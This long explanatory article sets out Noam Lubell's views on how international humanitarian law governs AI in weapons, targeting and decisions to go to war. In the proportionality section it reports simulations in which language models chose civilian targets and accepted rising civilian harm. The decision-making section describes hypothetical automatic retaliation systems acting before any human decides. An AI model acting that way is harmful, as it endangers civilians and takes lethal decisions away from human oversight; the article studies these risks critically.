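# Noam Lubell on international humanitarian law and AI in weapon systems

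## Noam Lubell, the rules of war, and the dispute over defining autonomous weapons

Noam Lubell is professor of the international law of armed conflict at the University of Essex in England. He studies how this law, which limits how wars are fought, applies to new military technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). He thinks existing rules already govern AI and is reluctant to say that AI requires new law. He also thinks that AI that helps to find targets deserves as much concern as weapons that fire by themselves, and that armed forces need detailed guidance more than they need another treaty. He set out these views on 23 March 2023 in oral evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), part of the upper house of the British Parliament. He gave evidence alongside two other lawyers, Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London and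 Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and wants new rules on autonomous weapons.

From 2010 to 2018 Lubell was rapporteur of the International Law Association's Committee on the Use of Force, and from 2013 to 2019 he held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy, according to the University of Essex's *Professor Noam Lubell*, a staff profile. The profile also lists a senior research fellowship at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States, on the legal side of new military technologies, and a 2025 grant from the same laboratory for work on law and AI-enabled systems in conflict. In April 2026 he became Pro-Vice-Chancellor for Research, a post on the university's executive committee. (The University of Essex's *International law expert appointed as Pro-Vice-Chancellor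 for Research* (2026) puts the Johns Hopkins fellowship in the past tense; the profile has it as current.)

Lubell was interested in military robots well before the present wave of AI. Dawn reported that, ahead of his November 2013 inaugural lecture on robot warriors, terrorists and private contractors, he said there was no clear line between "automated" machines, which respond predictably to a set event, and "autonomous" ones, which adapt, and that any line that did exist had begun to blur.

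### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers those most relevant to autonomous weapons. It treats the rules on attacks as customary law as well, so they bind even states that never joined the protocol.

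The starting point is distinction (Articles 48 and 52), which requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front qualifies only while the army uses it that way.

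People can change status even faster. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. A soldier who was firing a minute ago and is now unconscious is no longer a lawful target.

IHL permits some attacks that harm civilians. The rule of proportionality in attack (Article 51(5)(b)) forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A commander may shell an ammunition depot knowing that the blast will wreck an empty barn next door. Bringing down a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof would break the rule. No formula covers the cases in between, and whether a commander complied depends on what he or she could reasonably foresee, not on the outcome.

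Article 57 puts these limits into practice by requiring precautions in attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that it would be unlawful. For example, an aircrew may have to wait to release a bomb if a school bus turns into the street.

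Weapons review (Article 36) comes first. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must check whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a new artillery shell, lawyers would ask, among other things, whether gunners can direct it at a specific military target. Lubell told the committee that software is harder to review because it can keep changing after the lawyers have approved it, and someone has to decide when to review it again.

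These rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Whether a state may resort to force is governed by a separate body of law, jus ad bellum. A state that invades its neighbour violates jus ad bellum even if it attacks only military targets. The neighbour is entitled to defend itself, but it violates IHL if it shoots its prisoners. Both bodies of law contain a rule called proportionality, but they are different rules. In jus ad bellum, proportionality in self-defence limits a state's forcible response to what it needs to defeat an attack or threat. In IHL, proportionality requires weighing civilian harm against the gain from a particular strike. Lubell has also written about AI and jus ad bellum, in a 2018 paper with Murray and the American lawyer Ashley Deeks on decisions to go to war.

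### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Armed forces treat an attack as part of a cycle. They gather intelligence, identify a possible target, select it, attack it ("engage" it, in military language) and assess the result, which informs the next round. The weapon most people imagine when they hear "killer robot" carries out several of these steps. Murray gave the committee the example of a drone that flies over a battlefield to identify and engage enemy tanks.

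But AI can also be used at only one step. During intelligence work, software can sift data from more sensors than analysts could follow. During identification, it can pick out objects in imagery; Lubell mentioned two object-detection systems, SPOTTER and SQUINTER, that were already under consideration. Before an attack, planners use tools that estimate the likely civilian harm. During engagement, defensive guns fire on incoming missiles faster than any crew could react.

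In one of Murray's examples, an AI system uses intelligence to identify a target, the result goes into a targeting matrix, someone selects the target for attack, and an ordinary fighter jet drops the bomb. Only the identification was autonomous, and it happened elsewhere, perhaps well before take-off. Murray added that such systems typically use correlations to estimate the probability that, for example, an object is a tank or a man belongs to an armed group. If the inference is wrong, the pilot will hit the wrong target even if they fly the mission perfectly.

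Lubell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that he was not particularly worried about Britain or like-minded states rushing out weapons that choose and kill their own targets, though others might. He was at least as concerned about AI being used early in intelligence analysis, feeding into operations that everyone believes are entirely human. He said that police use of AI had already run into problems of bias, and he saw a risk that the same problems would recur in military target identification.

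### Whether to define autonomous weapons

The committee's chair opened by asking how the witnesses would define an autonomous weapon system, and why it mattered. Lubell doubted that the debate needed a definition, and gave four reasons for not rushing into one. Almost any definition covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Definitions focus on autonomy, but the concerns come mostly from AI. Autonomy is a property of particular functions, so it is hard to call a whole system autonomous. And the field moves so quickly that new systems would soon fall outside any agreed definition.

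Hinds replied that the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as "a weapon system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a signal, and a match with a stored "target profile" triggers the strike. The weapon does not have to contain AI.

None of the witnesses tested all four of Lubell's reasons against the same set of weapons. A simple test using a land mine, a radar-homing missile and a supervised AI system shows that some parts of his case are stronger than others.

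Lubell is largely right about old weapons. The ICRC's definition covers the land mine, as Hinds readily said, along with air-defence systems on warships and active protection systems on tanks. Radar-guided guns for defending ships have been in service since the early 1980s, and more than twenty other states have adopted the best-known of them, the US Navy's Phalanx, according to the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026). Lubell's example was missiles from the same decade: active radar homing missiles, which carry their own radar, and anti-radiation missiles, which steer towards an enemy radar's emissions. Whether the definition covers these missiles depends on how the crew uses them. The ICRC excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigating or in "locking on" to a target that a person has already chosen. So a missile that a pilot fires at one particular aircraft is not an autonomous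 weapon system, while one that a crew launches to hit whichever enemy radar switches on probably is.

"Supervised" is also ambiguous. A system falls outside the ICRC's definition if an operator must approve each strike, but inside it if the operator only watches and can stop the system. The ICRC thinks almost all autonomous weapons now in use have the second kind of supervision.

Hinds did not think it a problem that the definition covers old systems. The ICRC wants to start with a broad category of everything that might need regulation, then prohibit a much smaller group of weapons within it. Phalanx-type guns would stay lawful under limits that navies mostly observe already. In her view, the whole category is distinct because the user does not know the specific target, the precise time or the place where the force will land.

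Hinds's test is good but imperfect. The soldier who buries a mine knows exactly where it will explode, but not when or under whom. The pilot who has picked out one enemy aircraft has a fair idea of all three, as does the operator who approves a strike that an AI system has recommended. But this operator may not know whether the object on the screen is what the software has labelled it, and the test does not cover that kind of ignorance.

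It is also the kind that bothers Lubell, so his complaint about autonomy and AI applies most strongly to the supervised system. A program that marks vehicles as hostile can in practice determine who gets hit, even though a person presses the button every time. Hinds put decision-support systems (software that analyses data or recommends action while a person takes the decision) in a separate group because they do not take over selecting and attacking targets, and the ICRC's paper leaves them out of its scope. She said they could produce good results under the right conditions, provided that armed forces allowed for automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even against their own judgement.

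Lubell used the land mine as an example of "dumb autonomy", to show that autonomy by itself was not really the issue. But mines contain no AI and have still done enormous harm to civilians, because nobody is there to judge who has stepped on them. Most states thought this serious enough to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. Lubell could fairly answer that mines now have their own treaties and that the committee was looking at newer problems, but the mine is still hard to reconcile with his remark that the AI matters more than the autonomy.

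The two sides are closer on the point about functions than they first appear. Hinds accepted it, and the ICRC's wording already covers only two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. A mine does little else, so the whole device can be called autonomous without confusion. A homing missile may be autonomous only in its final approach, and the AI system only in detection, so for both it helps to specify the function.

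The pace of change is also a stronger objection to some definitions than to others. Hinds agreed that a definition tied to a particular technology would soon be out of date, and said the ICRC had therefore tied its own to the process by which force is applied. The ICRC's definition covers both a contact mine of 1907 and a learning drone swarm that nobody has yet built. It may be harder to apply to the networked armed forces that Murray described, with AI spread through every sensor and data feed, because it could be unclear where the "weapon system" begins.

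Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, objected that legislators have to start somewhere and could hardly ignore the definitions that the US Department of Defense, NATO, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had already produced. Lubell was not sure that these offered a common starting point. He said that the United States and Britain had at times been talking about the same systems when one said it used autonomous weapons under human supervision and the other said it had none and never would. That example could also be an argument for agreeing on a definition, but Lubell preferred to begin with the use of AI in the targeting cycle and in military operations generally. He later reminded the members that their committee's title referred to artificial intelligence in weapons systems, not autonomous weapons.

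When the Bishop of Coventry asked whether lawmakers would need a definition at some point, Lubell conceded that anyone who wants a new legal instrument on a particular category of weapons "absolutely" has to define that category. Much of the disagreement over definitions therefore follows from a disagreement over whether to have a treaty. The ICRC wants one, so it must say what the treaty would cover. Lubell would rather clarify rules that apply to every weapon, and he sees no harm if some of that guidance also applies to weapons without AI. "AI" is at least as hard to define as "autonomous", so his approach has a boundary problem too, but the boundary matters less when the same rules apply on both sides of it.

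States have since made some progress on the wording. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and a group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) worked on a text from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the version in the summer 2026 draft report workable and principled, and urged states not to narrow it. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). However, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*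 that the CCW's review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that talks will continue until 2028.

According to the UN transcript of the session, the group's chair said shortly before the text was adopted that what he called a working characterization depends entirely on what a system is capable of. He said the group had considered proposals to go by a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On that reading, a munition with an autonomous mode seems to count even when an operator is steering it by hand, which brings in still more existing weapons, much as Lubell had warned. Still, there is a case for going by capability, since Hinds had told the committee that the ICRC often cannot tell which mode a munition in a current conflict is using.

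The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as one particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system chooses. A weapon that chooses from a class still meets the characterization, so whether the anti-radiation missile meets it again depends on the task its crew has set. Murray's fighter jet, flown by a pilot against a target supplied by an AI system, appears to fall outside the new wording, as it did the ICRC's.

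## How Lubell applies distinction, proportionality and precautions to AI weapons

When the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee asked about legal concerns, Lubell said that people sometimes mistake technological problems for legal ones. He argued that IHL already prohibits using a weapon in a setting where it cannot do what the law requires. Some AI systems cannot meet those requirements for certain tasks, so using them for those tasks is unlawful without any new rule.

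The first premise is hard to dispute. Murray thought the law was very clear that armed forces may not use a tool that cannot comply with IHL, and Hinds agreed that existing rules already prohibit inherently indiscriminate weapons. But the premise concerns how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. A gun that cannot tell a soldier from a fisherman may be lawful on a warship that fires it only at incoming missiles, but unlawful on a harbour wall. Lubell likewise said that a system that fails at one task might still be usable for another.

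The second premise is empirical, and Lubell was speaking in March 2023.

### Distinction: the toy gun and the slumped soldier

Lubell said that most systems could not tell a short soldier with a real gun from a child with a toy one, or a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle from a sniper about to fire. The two people in each pair have nearly the same outline, but only one is a lawful target. Under his argument, nobody may let such a system select human targets where it might encounter a child or a wounded soldier.

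Nobody seems to have published a test of exactly these cases since. The closest is *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), which combined drone video with wearable sensors to help medics assess battlefield casualties. It classified people's actions correctly 85.7% of the time, so it got about one in seven wrong. Medics can tolerate that error rate because they will examine the casualty themselves. The system would be a poor basis for deciding whether a man on the ground is still fighting, and an enemy soldier is unlikely to be wearing the attacker's sensors.

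Tests of target recognition often measure something easier than identifying lawful targets. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) covered people and vehicles in a military setting but merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single class. A good score there means that the software can find a vehicle, but not that it can tell whether attacking the vehicle would be lawful.

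*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) came closer to the legal question because three small commercial AI models had to deal with civilian drones as well as hostile ones. Each model got at least one drone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 classified a white quadcopter as harmless, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the same one as hostile, citing its propeller guards. The strongest models of late 2026 might well do better, though small ones are more likely to fit on board a drone. Lubell's claim still looks roughly right on this evidence, but it is less secure than in 2023.

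Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, after AI identified the targets. The Ukrainian manufacturer said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". By Lubell's reasoning, such an attack is lawful only if everyone in the area is a lawful target and remains one until the drones arrive. It is hard to see how the operator would know if someone stopped being a lawful target by surrendering.

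Some cases would also remain ambiguous with a perfect camera. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. A thief who wants to sell them keeps civilian protection, but one who is stealing them for the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts, and the two thefts may look identical. A white flag is ambiguous too, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk. A human soldier may have no more visual information than the machine, but can shout a question or wait. "Technological" describes the toy-gun problem well, but it fits the thief less well, because better image recognition will not reveal someone's intentions.

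### Proportionality: estimating harm and weighing it

Lubell applied the same argument to proportionality in attack. Estimating civilian harm is a prediction like many others, and software already helps with it. The task is to predict how many people will die, given the bomb, the building and the number of people who usually sleep there. Planners can compare the prediction with the actual number of deaths and improve the model.

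Weighing that harm against the military advantage is harder to automate because the two have no common unit. The advantage also depends on timing. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the night before enemy tanks cross it and nothing the night after. States also disagree about which advantage to count. Several, including Britain, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, so a strike on one radar can count as part of disabling an air-defence network. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, but not for every strike a weapon makes while it is switched on.

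Lubell said in 2023 that nobody could imagine a machine doing this balancing, "at least for the time being". That is now slightly dated, because a language model will choose between possible strikes on request, but whether anyone should trust its choice remains an open question. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as the decision-makers. All three models chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with Drinkall's average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Newer models have since overtaken these three, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would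 behave.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulated human-AI team that tries to suppress an air-defence network without bombing it, while limiting damage to civilian internet cables. The team could reach a lawful balance at first, but it was fragile when uncertainty was high. The result depends heavily on how the researchers modelled factors such as trust and expertise, so it is weak evidence about real headquarters. Still, neither study gives a commander much reason to let an AI make the proportionality assessment.

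### What follows if machines improve

If software could recognise surrender and injury as dependably as a trained soldier, Lubell's argument would give no legal reason to bar its use against people. Lubell treats any remaining objection as ethical, and considers a new law on that ground a legitimate choice.

In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (2018), Deeks, Lubell and Murray asked whether algorithms that advise on going to war must match human performance or exceed it. They left that decision to states. They also wrote that an effective way for software to assess proportionality in self-defence "may only be a matter of time". That comment concerns proportionality under jus ad bellum, not the separate rule on proportionality in attack.

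Hinds's deeper objection was that IHL governs how people decide as well as what results. A commander who decided reasonably and in good faith may therefore have acted lawfully even if the attack goes badly wrong. It would seem to follow that a machine that merely arrives at the right answer has not done what the law requires of the commander.

This is hard to reconcile with Lubell's statement to the committee that weapons are tools, which execute functions but do not make decisions. Weighing lives against military advantage is a decision, so if tools cannot decide, even a better tool could not do the weighing, and the obstacle would be more than technological. One possible reply is that the commander decides in advance by setting the limits within which the tool operates. That could work for an attack on a radar in a desert, but it is much less convincing in a city, where the balance may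 change several times between launch and strike.

### Precautions: verifying what the software has found

Lubell said very little directly about precautions in attack. He warned that the problems of police AI could recur in military systems, and the University of Essex's *Essex expert in call for AI weapon systems guidance* (2023) repeated the warning two weeks after the hearing. He did not discuss the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, but the warning is relevant to it. Suppose a detector trained mostly on one country's vehicles labels farm lorries in another country as troop carriers. An analyst who accepts the label has not verified the target, and farmers there are at higher risk than other civilians.

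Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, goes into much more detail and divides the process into stages. People first decide which class of persons or objects they may lawfully attack. They then choose a method for sorting targets from everyone else, choose the features to sort by, and do the sorting. Finally, they find and identify each target. An error at any stage can kill a civilian. For example, even after careful legal work on one factory, pilots who fly too high may bomb a similar one by mistake. Wolf therefore argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage.

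The choice of features matters most when fighters wear no uniform. Wolf's example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. According to *+972 Magazine*, whose account is disputed, Lavender scored most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The signs reportedly included changing phones or addresses often and being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant. These signs are proxies that don't make a person a lawful target, and displaced civilians also change address often.

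Wolf would begin by measuring how many of the people the system flags are civilians. That figure also helps to show which further precautions are "feasible", since commanders may consider military drawbacks when judging feasibility. If a system flags 1,000 people (an invented total, with error rates from Wolf's examples) and two in ten are civilians, halving the error spares 100 of them. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, the same improvement spares five, and Wolf accepts that the delay and computing time might then count for more. In another of Wolf's examples, a stricter threshold that flags only people who show every sign cuts the error to one in a hundred but misses half of the real fighters. Lubell asks for this sort of detailed guidance, though it still leaves the commander with a difficult judgement.

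Mistakes at these early stages can be terrible with or without AI. In February 2026 a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 schoolgirls. US investigators reportedly found that the school had been identified as a military base because of outdated data, according to Völkerrechtsblog, and their internal report blamed human error. Just Security noted that officials have called an AI-assisted targeting system an unlikely source of the error. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI nevertheless sped the faulty intelligence into a strike and left fewer chances to check it. That is plausible, but the preliminary findings do not establish it. Völkerrechtsblog proposes that the duty to verify should include checking the accuracy of any AI involved, which makes sense whatever the investigators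 conclude.

The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from taking precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If a remotely piloted drone would let its crew call off the strike at the last moment, the rules may require the attacker to use the drone.

### Reliability and predictability

Hinds wanted to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, but Lubell questioned whether predictability was the right test. He described a loitering weapon that circles an area searching for radar signals, and suggested that it is unpredictable but reliable. Its user does not know which radar it will attack, or when, or whether it will find one, but does know that it will either hit a lawful target or destroy itself.

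The distinction was already in the 2018 paper. Deeks and colleagues discussed systems that respond automatically to an attack, using neural networks in which nobody can foresee every step. They thought this might be acceptable if the programming kept all possible steps within the law. But they were more guarded than Lubell was in 2023. They saw a conflict with the need to explain a use of force, and wanted such systems to take only the minimum defensive action.

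In a hypothetical case, a force launches a loitering weapon for six hours over an area with one enemy radar, next to a school that has stood empty for months. Two hours later, displaced families move into the school. The radar then switches on, and the weapon destroys it along with part of the school. The weapon worked as intended and hit a lawful target, but a commander who knew about the families might have had to call off the strike as disproportionate.

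Whether the commander broke the law depends largely on what was foreseeable at launch. According to the ICRC, users must assess every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its use, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The launch was probably unlawful if families had been moving into empty buildings all week, but it may have been lawful, despite their deaths, if nobody could have expected them to be there. The duty to cancel an attack protects civilians only if someone is watching and can still stop the weapon.

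So a weapon can reliably recognise radars without its attacks being reliably lawful. Lubell's example assumes that the weapon can only act lawfully. For that to be true, the user would have to keep the flight short, the area small and civilians out of it. Hinds proposed much the same limits for the weapons that the ICRC would not ban.

Lubell and the ICRC also use "unpredictable" differently. The ICRC means weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A weapon that seeks out radars over an empty desert probably isn't unpredictable in this sense, even if nobody knows which radar it will hit.

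### The ICRC's two proposed prohibitions

The ICRC told journalists in August 2026 that it wants to ban only two kinds of autonomous weapon (Al-Monitor, 2026). The first is unpredictable weapons, mainly those whose machine learning changes how they work after launch, and swarms whose members produce behaviour that nobody designed. Whoever uses such a weapon does not know what it will hit. Lubell said that many existing rules already forbid a weapon that might attack anything. The ICRC largely agrees, since it bases this proposal on the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. They still disagree about whether to write a new treaty rule.

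The other proposed ban covers weapons that target people. Because a person's status can change within seconds, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which could breach the rule against denying quarter. The ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to police forces and criminals. Lubell gave his usual answer to the point about recognition, which is that the systems cannot do it yet, so nobody may use them in ways that depend on it.

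That answer does not address the ethical part of the case for this ban, which the ICRC (2022) put first in its wording. Hinds told the committee that a 2017 meeting of ethicists and other experts had confirmed concerns about human agency, moral responsibility and human dignity. Even a machine that never mistook a child for a soldier would kill people whom no human had individually decided to kill. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Better technology cannot remove this objection, because it applies even when the target is lawful.

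Lubell shared some of these concerns but did not think they were peculiar to war. AI will also affect who lives and dies on the roads and in hospitals, and he wanted a single debate about all of it. Lord Browne replied that defence is special because armed forces train people to use lethal force. He has a point, since a weapon that kills a soldier has done what its makers intended, unlike a car that kills a pedestrian. But the ethical objection also has a difficulty, because artillery crews have long killed soldiers they never saw or individually chose. The best answer is probably that the gunners at least chose where and when to fire.

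### Whether precision saves civilians

Lubell thought greater accuracy in AI weapons might reduce civilian deaths, as their supporters often say, but warned that it could also make more attacks lawful. In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to destroy a command post in a residential street, but the only available bomb would be expected to kill 40 civilians. That is excessive for this target, so the strike does not go ahead. The force then acquires a precise weapon that would be expected to kill three civilians. That is not excessive, so the strike is lawful and goes ahead, and three civilians die who would otherwise have lived.

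For a target so important that 40 deaths would not have been excessive, the same weapon saves 37 people. The overall effect therefore depends on the number of strikes of each kind. At three deaths each, thirteen newly lawful strikes would kill 39 civilians, more than the 37 saved in one strike that would have happened anyway.

There is little evidence on which effect is stronger in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose when the AI arrived, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the rise, but the findings do not support the optimistic view.

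Hinds rejected the link between autonomy and precision. Precision comes from guidance such as GPS or lasers, she said, and a remotely piloted aircraft can have it too. Autonomy as the ICRC defines it makes a weapon less precise, since the user no longer chooses the specific target. When Lord Grocott asked for examples of autonomous weapons improving compliance with IHL, she could not give any.

She is right about hitting the chosen target, but choosing the right target is a separate problem, and AI could help with it even if the weapon has no autonomy. Lubell mentioned object identification projects that might become better than current systems at distinguishing military objects from civilian ones. Murray suggested software that models how a particular building would respond to a blast. Both are still only possibilities, and both would also make some new strikes lawful.

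### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Lubell proposed no way to review software that changes after approval, "sometimes even of its own accord". The ICRC says a state must review the weapon again whenever a change affects how it selects or engages targets.

Deciding whether a change to a weapon requires a review is much simpler for a new warhead than for a neural network. Engineers might retrain a detector to recognise a new type of tank and unknowingly make it worse at recognising ambulances. They would find out only if they tested it on ambulances again, so deciding whether a review is necessary already requires much of the work of a review. A state could lock the software after approval and run every new version through a fixed set of tests. But even a locked detector can become unsafe if the enemy changes its camouflage or civilians start driving different vehicles.

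When software learns during a mission, there is no time to review the changes, which is one reason the ICRC thinks such weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature. A program that only labels images for intelligence analysts might never get a legal review if the state does not regard it as a weapon, means or method of warfare.

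## Human judgement and responsibility when AI advises

Lubell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the use of AI in intelligence analysis concerned him partly because of the scale of the decisions it informs. The members had been discussing attacks that might involve 50 people. If analysts use AI to judge whether another country is about to attack, their conclusion may help to start a war. Leaders would still make the final decision, but software would have selected and scored much of what they read.

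Lubell had looked at this problem five years earlier with Deeks and Murray. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force*, Deeks (2018) thought their project was the first on the role of AI in states' decisions to use force.

### From early warning to automatic retaliation

The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers accept that it may also act against an imminent attack, and some would let it act even earlier, in the "last feasible window of opportunity". Deeks and colleagues expected governments to use machine learning here because the judgement involves so much prediction. Software could look for moving missile launchers or a surge in intercepted messages and estimate how likely they are to lead to an attack. It could also compare the damage a state would suffer by waiting, the damage it would cause by striking needlessly, and the damage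 the enemy would do in return. Deeks and colleagues doubted that leaders deciding on war weighed errors as carefully as health officials, who routinely analyse false alarms and missed cases, so a good system might improve on present practice.

Other programs could help to plan the response, for example by recommending a strike on a command centre over one on a missile site. But proportionality in self-defence is harder to calculate than the civilian harm from one bomb, because it requires weighing the overall harm to the other state against the aims of the defence. The 2018 article cites work by Amichai Cohen and Lubell on "strategic proportionality" for this point. A thousand strikes might each satisfy the IHL rule and still add up to more destruction than the defence can justify, which software that assesses one strike at a time would not detect.

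In cyber operations, people may have no time to decide how to respond. Most automatic defences only block the intruder or disconnect from the network, but a state could also program a counter-attack that disables the attacker's machines. Its programmers would have to decide in advance how the system distinguishes an armed attack from a lesser intrusion, and what response would be necessary and proportionate in each case. If two states ran such systems, they could be in an armed conflict before either government knew. Deeks and colleagues compared this with the stock market crash of 2010, when automatic trading programs reacted to one another.

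An attacker could also provoke the system on purpose, by taking over computers in a neutral country's power grid and attacking from there, so that the victim's automatic reply blacks out the neutral country and draws it into the war. Physical weapons could cause similar accidents. Deeks retold a scenario from a *New York Times* blog in which an Estonian soldier on border patrol trips and fires his rifle. A Russian robot interprets the shots as an attack, and in less than a second robots on both sides open fire, leaving a dozen soldiers dead or injured.

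The remedy in the 2018 article is to let the machine do only what is needed to halt the attack, alert a person, and leave any counter-offensive to political and military leaders. This works well when disconnecting from the network is enough, but less well in the power-grid case, where even the smallest effective response might cause a blackout in an uninvolved country.

### Little data and contested law

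An early-warning system needs past attacks to learn from, but Deeks and colleagues pointed out that there have been fairly few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945, and that they differ so much that one may reveal little about the next. States also bluff. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but later in the decade it moved troops towards the border again without invading. Software that relied on troop movements could easily have confused the two. Deeks and colleagues suggested that states might have to put off building such a system until they had enough data.

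The law is also hard to code. Programmers would have to turn "imminent", "necessary" and "proportionate" into precise tests, although governments disagree about what these words mean and a new administration may reject its predecessor's view. Public agencies have already had trouble coding domestic rules on welfare benefits and on who may board an aircraft. A state that is reluctant to use force would also train its system on different examples from one that uses it readily. Two systems could therefore analyse the same satellite pictures and give opposite advice, each based on its own government's reading of the law. Setting the threshold for using force is a political choice, but someone else may make it without ministers noticing.

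### Why a warning of "90%" misleads

Errors can also build up when one program feeds another, which Deeks and colleagues called a cascade effect. Suppose image software slightly overcounts tanks. A second program takes the count as a sign of mobilisation, and a third uses that result to estimate what the enemy intends. By the time a minister reads the estimate, a small bias may have become a large one. The three results also look like separate pieces of evidence, although all three depend on the same tank count.

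Automation bias makes people reluctant to disagree with an AI system's advice. Deeks and colleagues cited studies of this effect and expected it to be worse in decisions about war. Officials may assume that the calculation is hard science or beyond their understanding, and none of them wants to have overruled a warning just before an attack.

The article's example of a bad warning is a machine that reports only that an attack "is estimated at 90%". Such a figure can mislead if it is really the system's detection rate. In an invented case, suppose that attacks occur in 1 of 200 crises, and that the system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the crises that end without one. Out of 2,000 crises, 10 lead to an attack and the system detects nine. It also flags about 100 of the other 1,990. So a warning is right about 9 times in 109, or 8% of the time, while a minister who hears "90%"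 may think that an attack is nearly certain. Even if engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, slightly more than half of the warnings would still be wrong.

The warning is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 0.5% to about 8%. That is high enough to justify putting air defences on alert and telephoning the other government, but far too low to justify striking first. A real calculation would be even less certain, because nobody knows how often such crises lead to attacks.

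Deeks and colleagues wanted the machine to show its evidence, such as satellite images of troops, signs of stockpiling and the other state's past behaviour. An official might then point out that the troops gather there every spring for an exercise. They also wanted users to know how accurate the system was, and officials to be trained to resist unwarranted deference to it. Explanations would help officials notice a missing fact like the exercise, but they wouldn't correct the mistake about the 90%, since every item of evidence could be accurate. To correct it, officials need to know how often past warnings turned out to be right.

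People worried about autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control". Deeks and colleagues called the idea "deceptively alluring but substantively vague and unhelpful". Its supporters have tried to define it by the person's role, the information available and how effectively the person controls the system, but each of these is open to interpretation. The minister in the example has complete authority over whether to go to war, but whether that is meaningful control depends on what the minister understands about the number, and the phrase includes no standard for how much understanding is enough.

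### When the advice reaches the brain

In *Cyborg Soldiers*, Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) examined brain-computer interfaces as an extreme form of keeping a human in the loop. These interfaces pass data between a brain and a machine through an implant or a device worn on the head. Most of the uses they discuss are hypothetical. In one, AI analyses what a soldier's eyes have captured, finds a threat the soldier has not consciously noticed, and sends an alert directly to the brain. The alert works like a comrade shouting "enemy to your left", and the soldier turns and fires.

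A human pulled the trigger, so a human was technically in the loop. But the device exists to make soldiers faster, and Lubell and Al-Khateeb thought it unrealistic to expect soldiers to question it before acting. The soldier may not even be able to tell the alert from his or her own thoughts, whereas someone who hears a shout knows that it came from somebody else. Lubell and Al-Khateeb called for research on whether soldiers can recognise when data comes from AI, and for training in how to stay in control of their own actions.

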